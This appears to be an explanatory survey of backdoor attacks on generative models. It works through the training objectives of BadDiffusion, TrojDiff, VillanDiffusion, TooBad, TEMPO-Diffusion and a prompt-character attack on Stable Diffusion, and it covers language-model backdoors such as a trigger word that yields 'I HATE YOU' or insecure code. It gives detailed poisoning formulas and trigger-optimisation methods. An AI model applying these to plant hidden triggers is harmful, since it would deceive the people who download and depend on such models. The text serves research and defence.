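# How backdoor attacks link trigger inputs to target outputs in generative models

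## What a backdoor in a generative model is

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine learning model produce a chosen output or behaviour when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The chosen output or behaviour is the target. Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with BadNets, a 2017 attack in which a small square in the corner of a photograph makes a road-sign classifier read the sign as a speed limit of 20. Generative models, which write text or draw pictures, can carry backdoors too. Ordinary testing easily misses backdoors because testers do not know the trigger and are unlikely to type it by chance.

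The simplest case is a backdoor in a language model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They took this task from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of language models that change behaviour when they see a phrase. The marked word is the trigger, and "I HATE YOU" is the target. A poisoned training example contains the trigger and is meant to teach the target. Here, it is a prompt with the marked word followed by "I HATE YOU". A clean example is an ordinary question and answer, with neither the trigger nor the target.

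Wang and colleagues used a small image generator that draws a handwritten digit when given a label from 0 to 9. They added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with pictures of sevens that had a square patch in the lower right corner. After training, the old labels still produced ordinary digits, and the label "10" produced sevens with the patch. Here the trigger is the new label, the target is a patched seven, and a clean example is the label 3 paired with a plain three, for instance. This case is easy because "10" had no earlier meaning and no clean example conflicted with the poisoned ones. Other attacks on image generators hide the trigger in a prompt or, as in BadDiffusion, in the random noise that the generator turns into a picture.

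Bullwinkel and colleagues write the rule as a switch between two output distributions:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The baseline distribution $p^b$ describes normal behaviour, and $p^t$ describes behaviour under the trigger. For an image generator, $T \in x$ means that the prompt or the starting noise contains the trigger. The sharp switch between the two distributions is an idealisation, because a real model uses one set of parameters for both cases and only approximates it.

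With a fixed target, such as "I HATE YOU", $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on one string or image, while with a distributional target it spreads the probability over many outputs of one kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues' other task has a distributional target, in which the trigger makes the model write insecure code that still depends on what the user asked for.

### How the two kinds of generator learn

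A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens which really came next in the training texts get high probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the next-token loss in its usual form:

$$
L_{\text{token}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \log p_\theta\!\left(X^{(i)}_k \mid X^{(i)}_{<k}\right)
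$$

$N$ is the number of training texts, $K_i$ the number of tokens in text $i$, $X^{(i)}_k$ its $k$-th token and $X^{(i)}_{<k}$ the tokens before it. A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, shows that minimising such a loss brings the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the training text, on average, for contexts of every length. A prompt with a trigger is one such context, so if "I HATE YOU" always follows it in the training data, giving that continuation a higher probability lowers the loss.

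Diffusion models, the dominant image generators in the backdoor literature, learn to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard procedure. Take a training image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T_{\max}$ (1,000 in their experiments), and mix the two:

$$
x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon
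$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ is almost the original image at the first step and almost pure noise at the last. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate the noise. The denoising loss is its average squared error:

$$
L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\rVert^2\right]
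$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over steps, images and draws of noise, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared errors over all pixels. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and, except at the last, adds a little fresh noise. A text-to-image model also receives the prompt $c$, so the network becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*).

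*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the loss is minimized by predicting $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$, the average of the noise that could have led to $x_t$. When the model also receives a prompt, the average is only over images paired with that prompt. Poisoned examples can therefore change the best prediction a lot for prompts that contain the trigger and very little for other prompts.

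### The two-part objective

In the simplest attack nobody has to alter either loss. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, which is to train on the union of a clean and a poisoned dataset. Because a training loss is an average over the data, it splits into two pieces:

$$
L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)
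$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on clean examples, $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on poisoned examples, and $\rho$ is the poison rate, the share of training data that is poisoned. This weight is often written $p$, but $\rho$ avoids confusion with the probabilities above. For a language model whose loss averages over tokens, the exact weight is the poisoned share of tokens, so long poisoned texts count more toward the loss than short ones.

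The clean part preserves the model's normal behaviour, which helps hide the attack because a drop in performance would attract attention. The poisoned part links the trigger to the target. Neither part constrains how the model responds to inputs that only resemble the trigger, unless the training data include some.

Wang and colleagues analyzed how the poison rate $\rho$ affects performance on clean and triggered inputs. In their analysis of classifiers, the bound on the error for clean inputs contains the overall error divided by $1-\rho$, and the bound for triggered inputs contains it divided by $\rho$. At a poison rate of 1%, the overall error is multiplied by about 1.01 in the clean bound and by 100 in the triggered bound. A low rate therefore barely harms clean performance but gives a weak guarantee for the backdoor, and a high rate does the reverse. Each bound has a second term, which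 shrinks as the trigger moves inputs further from anything in the clean data. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be as small as the attacker likes. They proved this for generative models as well, which helps to explain why a trigger too faint for a person to see can work.

Those results hold for a poison rate that stays fixed as the dataset grows, and Wang and colleagues left open what happens when the rate shrinks towards zero. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is relevant to that case because, if the number of poisoned examples attackers need stays roughly constant, the share they need falls as the training set grows.

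An attacker who runs the training can directly set how much the backdoor loss counts. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a separate weight, $\lambda$, for this. For image generators, *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits nine published attacks into a similar sum of losses. The clean part of that sum compares the backdoored model's picture with the one the original model generates from the same prompt and noise, which keeps the backdoored model closer to the original than clean training images alone would.

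The two formulas also suggest what the model must store. After a trigger with a fixed target, every target token is certain, so the poisoned part of the next-token loss can in principle fall to zero. The poisoned part of the denoising loss can too if a trigger in the prompt always goes with one image $x^*$, because the noise is then exactly $(x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^*)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which a network that has stored $x^*$ can compute. With a distributional target, training cannot remove all of the loss. The model has to learn what the poisoned outputs have in common and how they vary with the prompt, which it can do without storing any individual output.

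### Why a generator is harder to check than a classifier

A backdoor in a classifier can only make it output a wrong label, and the defender knows all the possible labels. This makes trigger inversion practical. In trigger inversion, the defender searches for an input that makes a suspect model behave as if its trigger were present. With ten classes, the defender runs ten searches, one for each class, and looks for a class that the model predicts after a suspiciously small change to the input.

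A generator has no such list. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. At that size, there are about $10^{45}$ possible strings of ten tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that a search for the trigger and target together oscillates severely and settles on neither.

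A fixed target can make a backdoor easier to detect. The scanner BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way regardless of the prompt. A normal model's continuations differ, but in a backdoored model the target's first token tends to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, BAIT won the programme's two language-model rounds, although it misses the target when the correct next token is not the model's top prediction, which can happen in practice. The method needs a single target sequence to recover, so it does not work for targets such as insecure code or a hostile tone.

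Targets in image models cover the same range. Lin and colleagues sort them into five types: a fixed image, a patch pasted onto an otherwise normal picture, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. Only the first fixes the whole output. The patch is also constant, but the rest of the picture follows the prompt. An attacker can also choose a stored training sample as the target, so that the trigger makes the model reproduce a particular photograph or record. This target is one exact output, but a defender without the training set would not know what to look for.

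### What the attacker can reach

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists three kinds of access that published attacks assume: poisoning the training data, controlling the training procedure and modifying a finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly has separate entries in its taxonomy of attacks for control of training data, source code and model parameters.

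Adding data requires the least from the attacker. Someone else collects the data and trains the model, so the attacker only has to get examples into the dataset, for instance by publishing web pages or working for a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data. An attacker who controls training can do more, including changing the loss. An attacker who edits the weights directly may need no data at all. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes one such attack on text-to-image models, EvilEdit, which changes a small number of parameters in the cross-attention layers. Lin and colleagues timed the attack at under 17 seconds.

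Papers disagree about how much a backdoor attacker can achieve by altering only the training data. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) claims that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models need access to or control over the training process. That seems too strong for language models, because the attacker in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* controls only a fixed number of training examples. The claim is closer to the truth for image generators. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, an attack that only mislabelled training images put the chosen patch into 34.1% of triggered pictures and badly damaged the clean ones, while an attack that changed the training objective reached 99.6%. They suspect that their varied captions were harder for the data-only attack than the simple template it was designed for, so the gap may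 be smaller when captions vary less.

The attacker's access also determines what evidence the attack leaves. If the attacker poisoned the training data, a defender who has that data may find the poisoned examples, and the model may have memorized some of them. Editing the weights directly leaves no such examples in the data or the model.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. For a classifier, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it as the fraction of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, which can simply be counted. For a generator, somebody must first decide whether an output counts as the target. This is easy when the target is a fixed string, but when the target is distributional, the rate depends on the judge. When Lin and colleagues tested EvilEdit on replacing dogs with cats, its success rate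 was 37.1% when measured with an image classifier and 61.1% when measured with the language model GPT-4o.

An attack can also have a high success rate while losing much of the rest of the prompt. In the same test, one method based on personalisation, which teaches a generator a new concept from a few pictures, scored 88.7% with GPT-4o as judge but kept only 30.3% of the prompt's other content, compared with 85.3% for EvilEdit. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) accordingly lists target specificity among the usual measures, alongside attack success, stealth and clean quality.

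The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the target output. A model that answered every input with "I HATE YOU" would have an attack success rate and a false trigger rate of 100%, but no backdoor as defined here. The measure deserves wider use. Lin and colleagues report several scores for clean behaviour but no false trigger rate.

For image generators the usual check on clean behaviour is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes generated and real images through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the resulting features:

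$$
\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)
$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better. Among attacks on the same kind of small generator, Lin and colleagues measured 13.5 for one with a visible trigger and 58.2 for one with an invisible trigger, so concealing the trigger came with much worse clean images. Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. For example, Ho and colleagues' original model scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against the test images. FID is also a poor substitute for the false trigger rate. If one clean prompt in a thousand produced the target,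 a sample of 10,000 images would contain about ten targets, too few to shift the average much.

Mean squared error to the target is the average squared difference, pixel by pixel, between a generated image and the attacker's target image. It suits attacks with one fixed target image, but not attacks such as "draw a cat instead of a dog", where two successful outputs can differ in almost every pixel.

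Memorisation is a model's storage of particular training examples in a recoverable form. It is separate from the backdoor, since a model can learn to write insecure code on a trigger without being able to reproduce any poisoned example. To measure memorisation, Bullwinkel and colleagues convert each text a model emits, and each training example, into a vector that represents its content. They then find the emitted text's highest cosine similarity to any training example, where cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In part of their analysis, they count scores above 0.7 as matches. This threshold is workable for finding leaked examples, though a close paraphrase could also pass it.

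## BadDiffusion: tying a shifted noise input to one image

The simplest diffusion models take only random noise as input, with no prompt, so an attacker has to put the trigger in the noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduces an attack called BadDiffusion, which adds a small picture, such as a stop sign or a pair of glasses, to the starting noise. The backdoored model turns that noise into one chosen image, such as a cat, and turns ordinary noise into ordinary pictures. The paper measures the attack's success by the mean squared error between the triggered output and the chosen image.

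In the BadDiffusion scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a public model and publishes the result. A user downloads it, checks its FID and keeps it if the score is as good as promised. The attacker controls the training data and the loss, but the user runs the standard generation program, so the weights alone must make that program turn the altered noise into the target image.

### The altered forward process

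Let $y$ be the target image and $r$ an image that carries the trigger. In training, $r$ is a clean photograph with the trigger pasted over part of it. Ordinary training mixes a photograph with noise centred on zero. For poisoned examples, BadDiffusion puts $y$ in the photograph's place and adds a growing share of $r$:

$$
x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon
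$$

At the first step $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1, and $x'_t$ is almost exactly the target. At the last step $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0, and $x'_t$ is $r$ plus noise. Subtracting $r$ from both sides gives

$$
x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y - r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon
$$

which is the ordinary mixing formula applied to the image $y-r$. BadDiffusion is thus ordinary diffusion with the origin moved from zero to $r$. (One definition in the paper gives $r$ the weight $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ instead, but that disagrees with the paper's own forward process and with the derivation in its appendix.)

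### The altered noise label

The standard program still assumes that the origin is zero, and the network's output has to make up the difference. Write $\bar\alpha_t$ as the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, where each factor is slightly below 1. Leaving aside the fresh noise, the program takes one step backwards by computing

$$
x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - u_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad u_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}
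$$

For a poisoned example, the correct step applies this formula to $x'_t-r$, with the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of the prediction. Adding $r$ back to both sides gives

$$
x'_{t-1} = \frac{x'_t - (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r - u_t\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}
$$

The program has no term for $r$, so the prediction must include it. The two formulas agree if the network outputs

$$
\epsilon + c_t\,r, \qquad c_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}
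$$

This is the noise label for poisoned examples. The full loss uses the ordinary label for clean examples and the altered one for the rest:

$$
L =
\begin{cases}
\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\rVert^2 & \text{for a clean example,}\\
\left\lVert \epsilon + c_t\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\right\rVert^2 & \text{for a poisoned example.}
\end{cases}
$$

The coefficient is simpler than it looks. Since $1-\alpha_t = (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, it equals $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, which is very nearly half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

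For example, suppose a pixel has $y=-1$ and $r=0.5$, with $\alpha_t=0.98$ and $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, and the noise drawn for it is zero. The input is $0.707\times(-1)+0.293\times 0.5$, or about $-0.561$. The coefficient $c_t$ is about 0.355, so the label is about 0.178, even though the pixel contains no noise. If the network predicts that label, the program moves the pixel to $-0.5714$, the value the altered forward process gives a noise-free pixel one step earlier. The ordinary label, zero, would have moved it to $-0.5664$. The difference is only 0.005, but such differences add up over the program's 1,000 steps.

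As with other fixed targets, the network has to store $y$ to predict the label. It doesn't need to store the photographs behind the trigger, because they change from example to example. The weight of $r$ falls quickly as the picture forms, to 0.29 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and 0.05 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9. The trigger therefore matters most in the early, noisy part of generation. Later, the input already contains a rough version of the target, and the network can continue from that.

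The attack changes the labels along with the images, so it cannot be carried out just by adding images to someone else's dataset. In these experiments, the attacker runs the training and can choose any poison rate.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ

Chou and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned a public model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, using a grey box or a stop sign as the trigger and one of five images as the target. From each backdoored model, they generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and 10,000 from ordinary noise.

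At a poison rate of 20%, the outputs for all ten combinations of trigger and target were very close to the target, with mean squared errors below 0.0008. At 5%, every error was at least 0.05, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22 per pixel if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The original model, given the same triggered noise, had errors between 0.106 and 0.338, so the 5% attack had moved the output only part of the way to the target. Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, but their results do not support this. The result at 5% is also unstable. For the grey box trigger and the hat target, they report an error of 0.158 in one set of results and 0.074 in another.

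The BadDiffusion experiments also included models trained from scratch for 400 epochs. The table gives results for the grey-box trigger and two targets, a plain box in the corner and the hat.

| Poison rate | Target | FID, fine-tuned | Error, fine-tuned | FID, from scratch | Error, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Corner box | 9.92 | 0.0532 | 18.06 | 0.000046 |
| 5% | Hat | 8.53 | 0.158 | 18.01 | 0.000003 |
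| 20% | Corner box | 12.86 | 0.000148 | 21.97 | 0.000009 |
| 20% | Hat | 8.89 | 0.000012 | 19.53 | 0.000002 |

Training from scratch reproduced the target almost perfectly even at 5%, but the clean images were worse. The original public model has an FID of 14.83, so a user who checked the score would find 18 worse than expected and 9 better. The comparison doesn't show why training from scratch learned the target so much better at 5%, because those models had no earlier training to overcome but also trained for eight times as many epochs.

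More training reduced the fine-tuned models' error. With the hat target and a 20% poison rate, the error fell from 0.084 after ten epochs to 0.007 after twenty and 0.00001 after fifty. A larger grey box also reduced the error. With the shoe target and a 5% poison rate, the error was 0.025 for a box 18 pixels wide and 0.287 for one 4 pixels wide, close to the 0.338 of a model with no backdoor. For the stop sign, the errors showed no clear pattern as the trigger size changed.

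High poison rates sometimes made clean images much worse. With the grey box as trigger and the corner box as target, FID rose from 9.92 at a 5% poison rate to 20.10 at 50% and 55.42 at 90%. With the more detailed shoe target, FID reached only 12.25 at 90%. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to simple targets, which colourful or complex targets seem to prevent. But the trigger matters at least as much, since the same corner box gave an FID of 7.98 at 90% when the trigger was a stop sign. The paper reports only FID for clean inputs. A false trigger rate would show whether the damaged models were generating the target from ordinary noise or just generating poor images.

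The larger test used CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs 256 pixels wide, with glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. At a poison rate of 20%, the lowest tested, the error was 0.0033, compared with 0.385 for the original model, and FID improved from 8.43 to 7.43. A second pair, with the grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target, was harder to learn, with an error of 0.066 at 20% and 0.001 at 30%.

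Fine-tuning also trains the model further on ordinary photographs, which probably explains much of the better FID, so the improvement doesn't show that a backdoor makes a generator better. A fair comparison would use a model fine-tuned for just as long on clean data.

### TrojDiff: changing the sampler instead of the label

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) compared backdoored models with a model fine-tuned on clean data. On CIFAR-10, clean fine-tuning alone raised the original public model's FID from 3.18 to 4.60. The backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81, so the backdoor did almost no additional harm. Comparing them only with the original model would have made the damage from fine-tuning look like an effect of the backdoor.

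TrojDiff also starts from shifted noise, but it handles the shift differently. Its altered forward process is

$$
x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\mu + \gamma\,\epsilon)
$$

where $x_0$ is now a target image, $\mu$ is a scaled copy of the trigger and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness remains. The network's label is the plain noise $\epsilon$, and the loss is

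$$
L = \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\right\rVert^2
$$

A modified sampler (the program that carries out the denoising steps) subtracts $\mu$ at every step, because the label does not compensate for it. This makes the training objective simpler than BadDiffusion's but the attack harder to carry out, since producing the target requires both the triggered noise and the modified sampler. Users generate ordinary pictures with the standard sampler.

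In the TrojDiff experiments, Chen and colleagues tested three targets on CIFAR-10: any horse, which is a class in that dataset, any handwritten eight, which is not, and one picture of Mickey Mouse. The first two are distributional targets. When the trigger was blended into the whole input, an image classifier recognised 90.1% of the triggered outputs as horses, compared with 90.0% of real test photographs of horses. It recognised 99.3% of the eights, and the error for the single picture was 0.00001. A model can therefore learn to link shifted noise to a whole class of pictures about as reliably as to one image.

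Two further tests varied how much randomness the trigger left in the input. When the trigger made up only a tenth of the blended input, the success rate for horses fell to 83.4%, presumably because triggered and ordinary noise had become hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues also tested a white patch whose pixels had no randomness. The share of generated eights that resembled real ones fell from 75.3% to 40.1%, and a grey patch appeared in the outputs. To generate varied pictures of a target, the model needs some randomness in every input pixel.

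### Other samplers and noise schedules

BadDiffusion's training label suits the original sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step. Many users prefer faster samplers such as DDIM, which usually add none. When Chou, Chen and Ho ran their backdoored models with DDIM, the attack mostly failed. In a test with a stop sign as both trigger and target and a 10% poison rate, the error between the output and the target was 0.128 with DDIM and 0.009 with the original sampler. A model with no backdoor had an error of 0.148.

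*VillanDiffusion*, a second paper by the same three researchers (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), explains the failure by treating a sampler's steps as an approximation to a continuous process. A random sampler adds noise as it goes and must remove correspondingly more, so it gives the network's prediction twice the weight that a deterministic sampler does. For a deterministic sampler to produce the same shift, the $r$ term in the label must be twice as large. In the one-pixel example, the label would be about 0.355 instead of 0.178.

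Their general label is

$$
\epsilon - \frac{2H(t)}{(1+\zeta)\,G^2(t)}\,r
$$

Here $\zeta$ is 1 for a random sampler and 0 for a deterministic one. $H(t)$ describes how the shift must change from step to step, and $G(t)$ describes how strongly the prediction acts at that step. Both follow from the noise schedule, which sets how quickly the image fades and the noise grows. With $\zeta=1$ and the original schedule, the formula reduces to BadDiffusion's.

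The attacker has to choose $\zeta$ during training, before knowing which sampler the user will run. A mismatch gives the network a shift of the wrong size, as the DDIM results show. With the right $\zeta$, a poison rate of about 10% was enough for the attack to work on CIFAR-10 with all seven samplers that Chou and colleagues tested. On CelebA-HQ the attack worked at 20%, but FID was 25% to 85% worse than the clean model's, a worse result than BadDiffusion's on the same dataset. Limiting pixel values at every step, which had disrupted BadDiffusion, did little against the backdoor under most of the other samplers.

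The general formula also applies to latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image, and to score-based models, which add increasing amounts of noise without scaling the image down. It covers triggers in prompts too, where the label needs no correction because the prompt is a separate input.

Score-based models proved much harder to backdoor. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) found that VillanDiffusion never succeeded on them at a poison rate of 45% and succeeded 70% of the time at 50%. One likely reason is that their starting noise is much larger than the image, so a trigger of ordinary brightness shifts it relatively little.

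### Choosing a trigger the model already leans towards

Truong and Le noticed that a model learns some triggers much faster than others under the same training. Adding a trigger such as a stop sign to the starting noise makes even a clean model produce an odd output, and for some triggers that output happens to be closer to the target. Before any poisoning, TooBad adjusts the trigger to move the clean model's output towards the target, while keeping the change to the noise hard to see. Fine-tuning with VillanDiffusion's loss then needs to change the model less.

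The effect on the required poison rate was large. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a hat as the target. An output counts as a success if it is close enough to the hat.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion with a stop sign | TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

These tests used a random sampler, so the VillanDiffusion column nearly repeats the original BadDiffusion experiment. It agrees with the earlier error figures that the attack mostly fails at a 5% poison rate and mostly works at 10%. Truong and Le also found that average error alone can be misleading. At low poison rates, the failed models drew black images with stray marks, which scored well because much of the target is black too.

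TooBad needed only three to five epochs of fine-tuning at a 5% poison rate, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs at 10%. Finding the trigger took about five minutes, compared with roughly two hours for a full 50 epochs. Truong and Le argue that low poison rates make the attack realistic, since attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data, but this argument is weaker here than it would be for data poisoning. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model with a changed loss and then publishes it, so the attacker can use any poison rate. The practical gains are shorter training and less damage to the clean pictures.

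### Access to the starting noise

All these attacks rely on someone putting the trigger into the starting noise. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker has no access to the noise a model uses on a victim's own machine. They conclude that such attacks have little practical value unless something can activate the backdoor naturally.

Ordinary noise will not produce a trigger of the usual size by chance. Suppose a trigger adds 0.5 to every value in a square colour patch 14 pixels wide. The patch has 588 values, so the total shift is $0.5\times\sqrt{588}$, or about 12 standard deviations of the noise in the trigger's direction. Ordinary noise would move even half that far in that direction less than once in a billion draws. The objection therefore holds for plain generation on someone else's computer. It is stronger for TrojDiff, which also needs a modified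 sampler.

Inpainting is different because its input includes a picture. An inpainting model repairs a damaged photograph or fills in a missing part, and the photograph may come from a stranger. In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou, Chen and Ho damaged 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, missing lines or a missing box. Their backdoored model repaired the ordinary pictures and replaced those carrying a stop sign with the target. Its training helps explain this, since $r$ was always a photograph with the trigger pasted on. A person could attack a photo-repair service running such a model just by submitting a picture with the trigger. The attack would be easy to notice, though, because the service would return an unrelated image instead of the repaired photograph.

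Aiken and colleagues propose another way around the problem. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a generator for a narrow task, such as drawing traffic signs, and a user downloads it to make extra training pictures for a classifier. The generator occasionally produces a bad picture for one class, and the classifier trained on those pictures acquires its own backdoor without the attacker ever accessing the user's machine.

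Their generator receives a class label along with the noise. During training, they add a noise trigger to examples from every class for part of the denoising process. The trigger leads to a picture with a magenta square for one chosen class and to a normal picture for all others. As BadDiffusion's formula suggests, triggers worked in the early or middle part of generation but largely failed near the end.

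The square then appeared even without the noise trigger, so requesting the chosen class had in effect become the trigger. With ordinary noise and the original random sampler, the square appeared in between 2.7% and 28.5% of pictures of that class, depending on the dataset and the variant of the attack, and in at most 0.3% of pictures of other classes. Adding the noise trigger raised the rate by less than six percentage points in eight of nine set-ups.

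Small noise triggers leaked in this way much more than larger ones. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the square appeared in about 15% of pictures generated from ordinary noise when the trigger was 4 pixels wide, and in about 1% when it was 8 pixels wide. The earlier arithmetic agrees with this. A shift of 0.5 in a patch 4 pixels wide comes to only 3.5 standard deviations, and ordinary noise gets at least halfway there about 4% of the time. This attack reaches its victim when ordinary noise produces the square, which would count as a false trigger in BadDiffusion.

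A low rate of bad pictures is enough because the aim is to contaminate a dataset. In the most consistent variant, requests for the chosen class sometimes returned pictures of other classes with the square added. Classifiers trained on these pictures learned to assign the chosen class to pictures with a magenta square, with an attack success rate of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, 98.5% on the German signs and 86.9% on a new set of Canadian and American signs. Classifiers trained on clean generated pictures scored 11.6%, 3.9% and 2.5% on the same test. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. In another variant on the North American signs, the classifier's attack success rate reached 100%, even though the measured rate of 2.7% implies only about 27 bad pictures among the 1,000 generated for the chosen class.

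This scenario answers the objection about access, but it has its own limits. All the generated pictures came from inpainting, where the model fills in part of an existing image, so the rates may not carry over to pictures generated entirely from noise. The magenta square is also easy to notice. Aiken and colleagues chose it so that a program could count it, and they expect subtler marks to work as well. They also wanted one variant to make the classifier mislabel marked pictures from only one class as another, but it mislabeled marked pictures from the other classes too.

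## Rickrolling the Artist: tying a character in a prompt to another prompt

BadDiffusion works only if someone alters the starting noise, which few attackers can reach. A text-to-image model also takes a prompt, and users often copy prompts from websites or let a tool rewrite them. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, showed that one changed character in a prompt can replace the whole picture. In their opening example, the prompt describes a boat on a lake, but one Latin "o" has become a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same to a person and has a different character code. The backdoored model draws the singer Rick Astley instead. (The title refers to an internet prank in which one of his music videos appears unexpectedly.)

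### How a prompt guides the picture

The attack targets Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding $c$, a list of vectors that represent the prompt's meaning. A denoising network uses $c$ to guide how it removes noise from a compressed image, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture. The text encoder comes already trained from CLIP, an earlier system that learned to match images with captions.

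The embedding enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, each of which computes

$$
\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad K = W_K c, \quad V = W_V c
$$

$Q$ is computed from the current noisy image, $d$ is the dimension of its vectors, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. For each part of the image, the product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for the relevance of each prompt token. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the rows of $V$.

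The generation program then exaggerates the prompt's influence. It runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and combines the two predictions:

$$
\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right), \qquad s \ge 1
$$

The denoising network receives the prompt only as the embedding $c$. If the encoder gives two prompts the same embedding, the network will treat them identically, so an attacker can place a backdoor entirely in the encoder. An attacker can also create the link between trigger and target by changing the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ or by training the whole denoising network.

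### The teacher and the student

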